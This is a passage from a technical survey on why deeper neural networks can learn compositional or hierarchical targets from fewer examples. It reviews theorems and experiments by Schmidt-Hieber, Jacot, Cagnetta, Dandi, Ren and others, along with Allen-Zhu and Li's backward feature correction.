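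u·v = ½[(u₁ + v₁)² + … + (u_d + v_d)²] − 1

The second hidden layer computes the sawtooth with 6d + 2 units. The whole network's cost is of order d^(5/2). For depth-three networks of cost at most M, a norm-based bound limits the generalisation gap to order M³/√m. Substituting M = d^(5/2) and requiring a gap of ε gives the d¹⁵/ε² in the theorem.

The separation is about growth rates, and the sample sizes involved are far from practical. If all the unstated constants were 1, the number of examples that guarantees an error of 0.0001 at depth three would fall below the depth-two lower bound only from d = 133, where it would be almost 10⁴⁰. An error of 0.0001 is also very small for this target. A network that always outputs zero has an error of about 0.23 when d is large, so the shallow network could remove more than 99.9% of that error without contradicting the theorem. Parkinson and colleagues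 regard their bounds as loose in both directions. They also acknowledge that the target oscillates faster as d grows, which may make it unlike most functions people want to learn.

### Why the reverse separation is impossible

Parkinson and colleagues also proved that depth three never has an exponential disadvantage in this setting. Suppose a depth-two rule learns some target from m₂ examples. Its output costs no more than memorising those examples, so some cheap depth-two network must approximate the target. Adding a layer that copies the input, using x = σ(x) − σ(−x), turns this into a depth-three network with a cost of at most

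4d/3 + (4/3)R₂

where R₂ is the cost at depth two. A cheap depth-three network therefore also approximates the target, and the norm-based bound again limits how many examples are needed.

The theorem still allows a deeper network to need far more examples. Its bound for depth three grows roughly as the sixth power of the number needed at depth two. If a depth-two network needs 1,000 examples, the theorem guarantees success at depth three only with about 10¹⁸/ε². It is therefore consistent with shallow networks doing better on particular tasks, as they did on Mori and Ueda's global labels.

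### Targets built in stages

The sawtooth target is a single, rather artificial family. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, studied a much broader class, in which the target is a composition of q + 1 stages:

f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀

Each output of stage i depends on at most tᵢ of the numbers it receives and has smoothness βᵢ. A smoothness of 1 means the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input, and higher values require more derivatives. The labels include random noise.

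Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error falls with the number of examples n at the rate of the slowest stage:

n^(−2β*/(2β* + t))

Here β* is the stage's own smoothness multiplied by the smoothness of every later stage whose smoothness is below 1. The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that, under mild conditions, no method can achieve a faster rate on the whole class.

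Suppose a target with eight inputs is a binary tree of seven functions. Four each combine two inputs, two combine those results in pairs, and the last combines the remaining two. If all seven have smoothness 1, every stage has t = 2 and β* = 1, so the error falls as n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.01 takes 10⁴ examples. For a general function of eight inputs with smoothness 1, the best possible rate is n^(−2/(2+8)) = n^(−1/5), and the same error takes 10¹⁰ examples.

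One rough function increases the number of examples needed to learn the whole tree. If the last function has smoothness ½ instead of 1, β* falls to ½ at every stage, and the tree needs 10⁶ examples. A general function with smoothness ½ would need 10¹⁸.

The theorem requires a network whose weights all lie between −1 and 1 and are mostly zero, with on the order of √n log n nonzero weights for this tree. The network must also have at least 9 log₂ n hidden layers, or about 120 for 10,000 examples. The full bound multiplies the rate by the number of hidden layers and by log² n, which turns 0.01 into about 100 at this sample size. Schmidt-Hieber thinks this factor is probably an artefact of the proof, but for now the 10⁴ describes how the error scales and is not a guarantee.

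Training must also come close to the lowest training error that any network in the class can reach. If the training error exceeds that minimum by more than the bound, the excess determines the test error.

### Why ten billion is not a lower bound for shallow networks

The figure of 10¹⁰ examples is the number needed for the hardest functions of eight inputs. The theorem does not establish that tree-shaped functions are among the hardest for a shallow network, so the example does not show that a shallow network needs 10¹⁰ examples where a deep one needs 10⁴. Showing that would require a lower bound for shallow networks that holds on the tree-shaped functions themselves.

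Schmidt-Hieber does prove such a bound for one competing method, wavelet estimators, which add up fixed, localised waves. The function to be learned is h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function of one number. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, with eight inputs and smoothness 1, wavelet estimators need at least 10¹⁰ examples to reach an error of 0.01, whereas the deep networks in the theorem need about 1,000.

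However, a single hidden layer can represent this particular target by having every unit respond to the same sum. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2025) point out in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality* that shallow networks can learn functions of a few weighted sums with a number of examples that depends on the number of sums, not the number of inputs. So a method without hidden layers can fail on a compositional target that a network with one hidden layer learns well.

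The same gap affects an early attempt by Lin to treat expressivity and generalisation together. A network with two hidden layers can identify the inputs inside a small d-dimensional cube. In the first layer, 2d threshold units test whether an input lies on the correct side of each face, and one unit in the second layer tests whether all these conditions hold. A network with one hidden layer of finitely many threshold units cannot do this when d is at least 2. Lin showed that adding the second layer, with bounded weights, barely increases the network's capacity, measured by how many functions are needed to approximate the whole class.

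The benefit appears when the target is zero in most of the input space. If a function of two inputs with smoothness 1 is nonzero in only 4 of 16 squares, Lin's error bound halves, the same reduction that four times as many examples would give. But Lin compares this bound with the best rate for all functions of that smoothness, including those that are nonzero everywhere, so the comparison does not prove that shallow networks need more examples to learn functions that are mostly zero.

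### Small weights instead of few weights

Practical networks rarely have mostly zero weights, so Jacot and colleagues looked for a bound that does not require this. They considered a chain of L shallow networks in which very wide hidden layers alternate with narrow ones. An ordinary network can take this form if its weight matrices have low rank.

Two quantities replace the count of nonzero weights. One is the largest slope ρ of each shallow network. The other is its F₁-norm, F. To calculate it, multiply the length of each hidden unit's incoming weights, including the bias, by the length of its outgoing weights, and add up the results. F is the smallest total among all the ways to build the same function. Splitting a unit into two half-strength copies leaves the total unchanged, so F does not grow with width. The complexity of the chain is

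(ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_L) × the sum over ℓ of (F_ℓ/ρ_ℓ)√(d_ℓ + d_{ℓ−1})

where d_{ℓ−1} and d_ℓ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the ℓ-th shallow network. If the training loss is small enough, the test loss is at most of order complexity/√n.

Multiplying actual slopes avoids some of the overestimation that comes from multiplying spectral norms. A zigzag that goes up and down a hundred times with slopes of 1 and −1 needs large weights, but it never magnifies the difference between two inputs, so it contributes only a factor of 1 to the product.

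For a target built in stages, Jacot and colleagues obtain a rate of n^(−2/(2+r)), where r is the larger of 2 and the highest value of (inputs + 3)/smoothness at any stage. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that globally minimises the training loss plus a multiple of the network's complexity. Minimising a similar objective is NP-hard even for shallow networks.

The theory gives no reason to add more layers than the target has stages. In the proof, surplus layers copy their input, and each one adds to the complexity. Residual connections remove this added complexity but do not make the surplus layers useful.

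Jacot and colleagues tested the predictions on random functions that map 15 numbers to 3 and then those 3 to 20. They could set the smoothness of each stage separately. They compared 12-layer networks with a kernel method and a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units, using 100 to 50,000 training examples. On some of these tasks, the deep networks' error fell faster than the others' as the number of examples grew.

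In one case, the first stage had smoothness 8 and the second had smoothness 2. The formula that best matched the measurements gives an error proportional to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of examples, while a method that ignored the stages would be expected to achieve about n^(−0.21). Going from 100 to 50,000 examples would reduce the error by a factor of 22 at the first rate and 3.7 at the second.

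Size is unlikely to explain the difference. The shallow network had about 1.8 million parameters, and the fully connected deep one had about 2.5 million if the 12 layers reported are all layers of weights. Tuning is harder to rule out, since the paper describes only one training schedule. The theoretical bound was about ten million times too large, although it fell at roughly the right rate. The networks were trained with a penalty on squared weights, which does not control slopes directly. Nobody knows how close training came to the global minimum.

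*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler limit, on the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, adjusted for biases. It also allows networks of any width. The table applies each theorem to the eight-input tree, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What the theorem limits | Rate | Examples for an error of 0.01 |
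|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights | n^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| F₁-norms and slopes | n^(−2/7) | 10⁷ |
| Product of Frobenius norms | n^(−1/20) | 10⁴⁰ |
| Best possible rate without the tree structure | n^(−1/5) | 10¹⁰ |

For eight inputs, the guarantee by Huang and colleagues is much worse than one that ignores the tree. It improves by comparison as the tree grows, because its exponent depends on the logarithm of the number of inputs. When the number of inputs is a power of two, it has the better rate from 128 inputs onwards. Huang and colleagues say that their rates may not be optimal and that matching lower bounds remain open.

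### Do real targets have this structure?

These results on compositional targets assume that the target consists of simple stages, which may not hold for real data. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) give the broadest argument that it does in *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*. By translating the computation into a logic circuit, they prove that any function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is a composition of polynomially many functions, each with a small, fixed number of inputs. Recognising a cat therefore has this form if it can be computed in polynomial time.

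The argument does not explain why learning succeeds, because it also applies to functions that can be hard to learn. The parity of an unknown subset of bits and a cipher are both compositions of two-input gates. Danhofer and colleagues themselves cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all small circuits from examples. A counting argument like the one for 32-bit weights shows that polynomially many examples would be enough, so the obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of data. Examples of every intermediate result would make the problem much easier, but ordinary training data contain only inputs and final answers.

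A circuit may also have thousands of stages. The constants in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem depend on the number of stages in an unspecified way, so a fast rate for three stages is little evidence of a fast rate for three thousand.

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) gives a physical counterexample, the path of a mass under the gravity of several others. A few functions with a few inputs each do not determine that path, but a simulation can calculate it to a given accuracy by adding up the forces between pairs of bodies at each of many small time steps. The two positions are compatible because the path has a compositional form, but one with far too many stages for the fast rates to be of much use.

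Learning curves give some indirect evidence that real targets are easier to learn than the worst case. Jacot and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues' finding that the loss of language models falls roughly as n^(−0.095), and the fit to the Chinchilla models described earlier gave an exponent of 0.30. If the formula for squared error applied, these exponents would correspond to a hardest stage with about 19 and 5 inputs respectively, at smoothness 1. A general function of 1,000 inputs with the same smoothness would have an exponent of 0.002. So language must have some helpful structure, but it need not be compositional, because greater smoothness or data confined to a low-dimensional surface would also speed up learning.

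Experiments on images fit the compositional account better. Urban and colleagues found that depth helped networks with convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring values in stages, much more than fully connected networks.

But compositional structure is not enough to make depth useful. The energy of Mori and Ueda's magnetic chains is a composition in Schmidt-Hieber's sense, with two-input products followed by a smooth sum, yet their shallower network did better on that task.

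## When gradient descent exploits depth

The theorems on sample complexity assume an ideal rule that finds the best network. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it, but it can learn a hierarchical target if the features computed in the target's early stages correlate with the label. An early layer then learns a simple feature of this kind, and the next layer has an easier problem because it can use that feature as an input.

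Take 1,024 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

Searching for the last term directly would be slow because there are more than 45 billion products of four inputs. There are only 523,776 products of two inputs, and the average of y times such a product is 1 for x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, and 0 for every other pair. Once a layer has learned these two features, the next layer only has to learn to multiply them.

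Without its first two terms, the target is x₁x₂x₃x₄, the parity of four inputs. Multiplying it by x₁x₂ leaves x₃x₄, whose average is zero, and the average is also zero after multiplying by any other product of one, two or three inputs. A network that has found three of the four relevant inputs predicts no better than one that has found none. Extra layers don't help, because the first layer has nothing to learn. This pattern underlies Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture that gradient descent fails when shallow networks can barely beat guessing.

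### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of artificial classification tasks called the random hierarchy model. Each task generates inputs from their labels, much as a grammar generates a sentence. The label is replaced by one of m strings of s symbols, each of those symbols is replaced by one of m strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels, producing an input of s^L symbols. The rules are random but fixed for each task, and no two symbols can produce the same string, so the input always determines the label.

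With strings of two symbols and three levels, one input might develop like this:

class 1 → a b → d e f d → g h i g h h g i

The symbol d occurs twice in the third step. It becomes gh the first time and gi the second, so gh and gi are synonyms. With two classes and three synonyms for every symbol, the task has 2 × 3⁷ = 4,374 possible inputs.

A learner that recognises synonyms can replace each pair of symbols with the single symbol that produced it, which halves the length of the input. Repeating this L times gives the label. A network with L hidden layers could handle one level per layer.

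Cagnetta and colleagues trained all layers together by stochastic gradient descent, using networks wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero. Convolutional networks of depth L + 1, with filters that each covered one string, learned the task from about

n × m^L

examples, where n is the number of classes. "Learned" here means that the test error was below a tenth of the error from guessing. Fully connected networks deeper than L gave similar results. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs, even to bring the error down to 70% of the guessing error. The table applies the formulas to tasks with eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms for each symbol and strings of two.

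| Levels | Input length | Possible inputs | Examples for a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

The shallow-network figures rest on less evidence than this table might suggest. The main measurements of how the number of examples these networks need grows come from two-level tasks, where the difference between deep and shallow networks is modest. If all three quantities equal v, a deep network needs about v³ examples at two levels, and a shallow one needs a fixed share of v⁴. The far larger differences at three and four levels are extrapolations.

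The formula for deep networks follows from comparing a signal with sampling noise. Synonyms occur equally often in each class, but other strings usually don't, so a learner can identify synonyms by counting. Let v be the number of symbols at each level. For a given class and position, L successive choices among m options lead to one of mv possible strings. Each string therefore arises in about m^L/(mv) ways, and random differences between strings are of relative size

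1/√(m^L/(mv))

In a sample of P examples, about P/(nmv) combine a given class with a given string, so the relative noise in their frequency is about √(nmv/P). This noise equals the signal when P = n × m^L.

To check that trained networks use synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced strings in the input with synonyms and measured how much the second layer's output changed. The layer stopped responding to these replacements at about the sample size where the test error fell. Networks in the kernel regime, whose features stay fixed, needed exponentially many examples even when their architecture matched the task.

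They also constructed tasks in which every string is equally common in every class. The tasks are still hierarchical, but the early layers get no signal. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, this gives the parity problem. On these tasks, deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. For gradient descent to exploit depth, the lower levels of a hierarchical target therefore have to correlate with the label.

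### Learning the hierarchy one layer at a time

In January 2026, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn these tasks from inputs and labels alone. Their procedure trains one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input:

1. The layer receives only the first string of each input and learns to predict the label from it. One string says little about the label, so the best it can do is to output the probability of each class given that string.
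2. Synonyms give the same probabilities. The layer's output therefore identifies the symbol that produced the string, although the training data never show that symbol.
3. A fixed random transformation turns similar outputs into similar vectors and different outputs into nearly perpendicular ones. The next layer treats these vectors as its symbols and repeats the process with new examples.

Training each layer is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck. The layer uses the same weights for every string because the rules do not depend on position.

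The lowest layer is the hardest to learn because its signal is weakest. The theorem assumes that the lists of class probabilities for two strings that are not synonyms differ by at least about m^(−ℓ/2), where m is the number of synonyms and ℓ counts levels down from the label. With m = 8 and L = 3 levels, this minimum is 0.04 for the lowest layer, 0.13 for the next and 0.35 for the top one. The number of examples needed to learn the lowest layer grows roughly as m^L, which matches the measurements.

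Ren, Dandi and colleagues verified the assumption for randomly drawn rules in one setting, where the number of levels grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the input length. The network's designer also has to know the string length. The researchers do not prove that shallow networks need more examples. The support for that claim is still Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments and a heuristic argument.

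*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) covers much deeper hierarchies but requires far more informative training data, in which every example has many labels. The simplest labels depend on the input through a polynomial of fixed degree, and each more complex label depends in the same way on simpler ones. A photograph might have labels for dark regions and curves, then for wheels and windows, and finally for a car. The learner sees all the labels but does not know which are simple.

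The network in Daniely's proof is residual, and its blocks initially pass their input on unchanged. Training proceeds one block at a time and adjusts only that block's output weights, so each step is again a convex problem. The first block learns the simplest labels. Later blocks make those predictions more confident, until the predictions are accurate enough to serve as inputs for the next level.

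For a hierarchy of three levels and 10,000 examples, the theorem requires a network of more than 1,000 layers, even with the most favourable constants.

Any circuit of polynomial size, however deep, can appear in such a hierarchy because the labels can include the result of every intermediate step. The theorem therefore avoids the cryptographic obstacle described earlier, where a learner receives only inputs and final answers. Daniely acknowledges that ordinary training examples usually have only one of the labels that apply to them.

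A second theorem slightly loosens this requirement. It models the person labelling the data as a circuit whose intermediate values are hidden. The extra labels are majority votes over random groups of these values, and the hierarchy becomes learnable given enough such labels.

### Shrinking the problem from 10,000 dimensions to one

*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) studies targets whose d inputs are independent, normally distributed real numbers. Each target forms d^ε weighted sums of the inputs, where ε is between 0 and 1, then applies a polynomial to each sum and combines the results into a single number h. The label is a function of h. In the paper's main example, ε is ½, the polynomial has degree three and the label is essentially tanh(h).

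For 10,000 inputs, this target reduces 10,000 numbers to 100 and then to one. If each layer finds the right features, the effective dimension (the number of quantities a learner still has to consider) falls in the same way. The table shows how the required number of examples depends on d, ignoring constants.

| Method | Examples | For d = 10,000 | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | d² | 10⁸ | the quadratic part of the target |
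| Kernel | d³ | 10¹² | the cubic part as well |
| Depth two | d^1.5 | 10⁶ | a cubic approximation |
| Depth two | d³ | 10¹² | the next term, of degree six |
| Depth three | d^1.5 | 10⁶ | the whole target |

A kernel method works in all 10,000 dimensions. To fit a polynomial of degree j, it needs about d^j examples.

A network of depth two can learn the 100 weighted sums. These sums have d × √d coefficients, which is why learning them takes d^1.5 examples. The remaining problem has only √d dimensions, so learning a polynomial of degree j takes about d^(j/2) examples. But the tanh adds terms of higher and higher degree, and each needs more data than the last.

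A network of depth three can use its second hidden layer to compute h, a cubic polynomial in √d dimensions, which again takes d^1.5 examples to learn. The network then only has to learn a function of one number, which takes very few examples whatever the function's degree.

The proof for depth three relies on a special training procedure. The first layer takes several gradient steps, each on new examples, and its weight vectors are rescaled to a fixed length after every step. The second layer takes one large step, rescaled using the correlations between its inputs. The last layer is fitted by regression. The proof also requires the label to correlate with h and the polynomial to have a quadratic part. A target such as the sign of h₁h₂h₃, a parity of three such numbers, violates these conditions.

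Earlier work proved the limit for kernels, but Dandi and colleagues give a heuristic argument for the limit for depth two. For targets with more stages, they prove only that a layer can recover its feature if all earlier layers have recovered theirs perfectly.

Their simulations used more ordinary training. Networks of depths two and three both began to learn at around d^1.5 examples, but the depth-three networks went on to reach a lower test error than depth two should allow. Training all the layers together gave similar results to training them in sequence.

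### Products of products

Ren, Wang and Lee's July 2026 paper also limits what networks with several hidden layers can do. Its main example is the deep quadratic function, whose inputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability. For eight inputs, it is

f(x) = (1/√3) × [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ]

Each level multiplies pairs of terms from the level below. The coefficients divide the total variance of 1 equally among the three levels. With d inputs there are log₂ d levels, and the pairing at each level can be arbitrary, so the learner has to discover which terms are paired.

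The lower bound in Ren, Wang and Lee concerns networks with a fixed number H of hidden layers and widths that grow at most polynomially with d. It has two main conditions:

- The nonlinearity is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, but the ReLU does not, because of its corner.
- Each hidden layer's weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most d^c, where c is smaller than 2^(−2H−7)/H.

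Once d is large enough, every such network has a root-mean-square error of at least ¼, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero.

To prove this, Ren, Wang and Lee replace the nonlinearity in each layer with a polynomial. A low-degree polynomial can closely approximate a smooth function on a short interval, and small weights keep nearly all the values within such an interval. The degrees multiply from layer to layer, but the total degree stays far below √d when the number of layers is fixed. At least a third of the target's variance comes from products of √d or more inputs. Different products are uncorrelated on these random inputs, so a polynomial of lower degree cannot reproduce any of that variance.

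The condition on the weights is severe. With two hidden layers, c is below 1/4,096, so the theorem allows a spectral norm of 2 only when there are more than 2^4096 inputs. The theorem shows how the requirements grow with d, but it does not show that shallow networks fail at practical sizes.

The learning guarantee applies to a network with log₂ d + 1 layers, where the layers are trained one at a time on new examples. Each layer receives the original inputs and the features found so far, and forms every product of up to two of them. Coordinate descent sets each product's weight in turn while holding the others fixed, and the procedure removes products with weights close to zero.

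For the function above, there are 28 possible pairs of inputs in the first layer. The products of the four correct pairs each have a correlation of 0.29 with the target, and the others have none. The second layer multiplies first-layer features to learn x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈, each with a correlation of 0.41. The third layer learns the product of all eight inputs, which has a correlation of 0.58.

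The same feature can also appear twice, for example as the learned feature x₁x₂ and as the product of x₁ and x₂. Coordinate descent automatically gives the second copy a weight of zero once the first accounts for its share of the target.

The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in d, but the guarantee is very loose. With 1,024 inputs, the formula requires more than 10³⁴ examples per layer, even if its unstated constant is 1. The layers are also unusual, since they multiply features directly and discard some of them. Ren, Wang and Lee show how to convert the trained network into one with two more layers that meets every condition of the lower bound except fixed depth. They leave ordinary end-to-end training as an open problem.

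### When early layers need correcting

Training one layer at a time works in these proofs because the more complex parts of the target don't distort what the early layers learn. In the deep quadratic function, for example, x₁x₂x₃x₄ is uncorrelated with every pair, so it has no effect on which pairs the first layer selects. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, analyse targets where this protection is missing. One of their examples is

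x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ and the higher ones would use it to build the last term. But lower layers trained alone will fit the whole target as well as they can with a polynomial of degree four. The result might be

(x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

which mixes x₃ into a feature that should depend only on x₁. If training then freezes these layers, the layers above inherit the mistake.

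Training all the layers together can repair it through a process called backward feature correction. As the higher layers learn the last term, they remove its influence from the remaining error, so including x₃ in the lower layers no longer reduces that error.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a variant of stochastic gradient descent learns a class of such targets from polynomially many examples. The networks have quadratic activations and skip connections, and their depth must grow more slowly than log log d. The algorithm adds layers in stages but keeps training the earlier ones. Each level of the target must contribute much less than the one before, so that the lower layers start out nearly right and need only small corrections.

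They looked for the same effect in a wide 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. They first trained only the lower layers, then froze some or all of them and trained the rest of the network. The table shows test accuracy.

| Lower layers trained first | Accuracy at that stage | All of them frozen | All but the last eight frozen | Whole network trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67.3% | 69.8% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
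| 13 | 72.0% | 72.1% | 78.3% | 79.4% |
| 17 | 76.0% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| 21 | 76.9% | 76.1% | 77.6% | 79.1% |

Freezing the first nine layers lowered performance by 9.5 points compared with training all the layers together, even though the higher layers were still trained. Training eight of those nine as well eliminated the drop. The lower layers' weights changed little, with an average correlation above 0.9 between their values with and without joint training.

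The early layers may have fitted overly complex patterns, as in the polynomial example, but the experiment doesn't prove this. Layers that have to produce the final answer themselves may also discard information that later layers could have used. Either way, training in separate stages poorly describes how this network reaches its best accuracy, and the proofs that rely on it may describe only part of what ordinary training does.

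End-to-end training isn't always better, however. It performed about as well as training the layers in sequence in Dandi and colleagues' simulations, where higher-level terms interfere less with the first layer. Ren, Dandi and colleagues expect training in sequence to work when each layer's signal is correlated with the label, free of distortion from higher levels, and strong enough to identify useful features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's targets, higher levels do distort the signal.

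### What each result separates

These results differ mainly in how well they establish a limit on shallower methods.

| Source | Deep networks | Shallower methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues | measured sample counts | measured sample counts for one hidden layer |
| Ren, Dandi and colleagues | proved sample counts | no new limit |
| Daniely | proved sample counts, with all labels visible | no limit |
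| Dandi and colleagues | proved sample counts for depth three | proved for kernels, heuristic for depth two |
| Ren, Wang and Lee | proved sample counts | proved limit on approximation at any fixed depth |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | proved sample counts | proved limit on samples or time for kernels and some networks of depth two |

Only Ren, Wang and Lee prove a limit for networks with more than one hidden layer. Their limit is on approximation, so it doesn't cover the case where two networks can both represent the target but the shallower one needs more examples to learn it.

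Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments do address that case, since a wide enough network with one hidden layer can represent any of their tasks. Dandi and colleagues' simulations also address it. For networks trained by gradient descent, the most direct evidence that depth reduces the number of training examples needed is therefore still experimental, and it comes from artificial data.

### Do images and language look like this?

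The mechanism requires simple features to partly predict the label, and in images they do. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and that increasing the depth from seven to eight adds less than one percentage point. This fits their assumption that each level contributes less than the one before. It doesn't show that the later levels are built from the earlier ones, because many targets without a hierarchy would also produce diminishing returns.

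Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that if the images in CIFAR-10 had three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms for each feature, the formula would give 1,250 to 33,750 examples, which is about what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and the estimate is very sensitive to both. With four levels and 15 synonyms, the estimate would be 506,250 examples, ten times the size of the training set.

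The random hierarchy model also simplifies images and language considerably. Every rule is equally common, the rules contain no errors, and no string has two meanings. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding errors and unequal frequencies. The inputs in the theorems by Dandi and colleagues and by Ren, Wang and Lee are further from real data, since they are independent random numbers.

Daniely's case for hierarchies in real data is informal. People have described images and texts at many levels of detail, so the internet contains labels for simple concepts and for the complex ones built from them. A language model trained on it might learn the simple concepts first and then use them to learn the complex ones. This is plausible, but the theorem requires every example to have all the labels, which web pages don't provide.

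In language models, many middle layers make similar small changes, which does not look like a strict hierarchy with one level per layer. Cagnetta and colleagues propose testing for a hierarchy more directly by swapping synonyms in a text and measuring at which layer, and after how much training data, the swaps no longer change a model's internal features.
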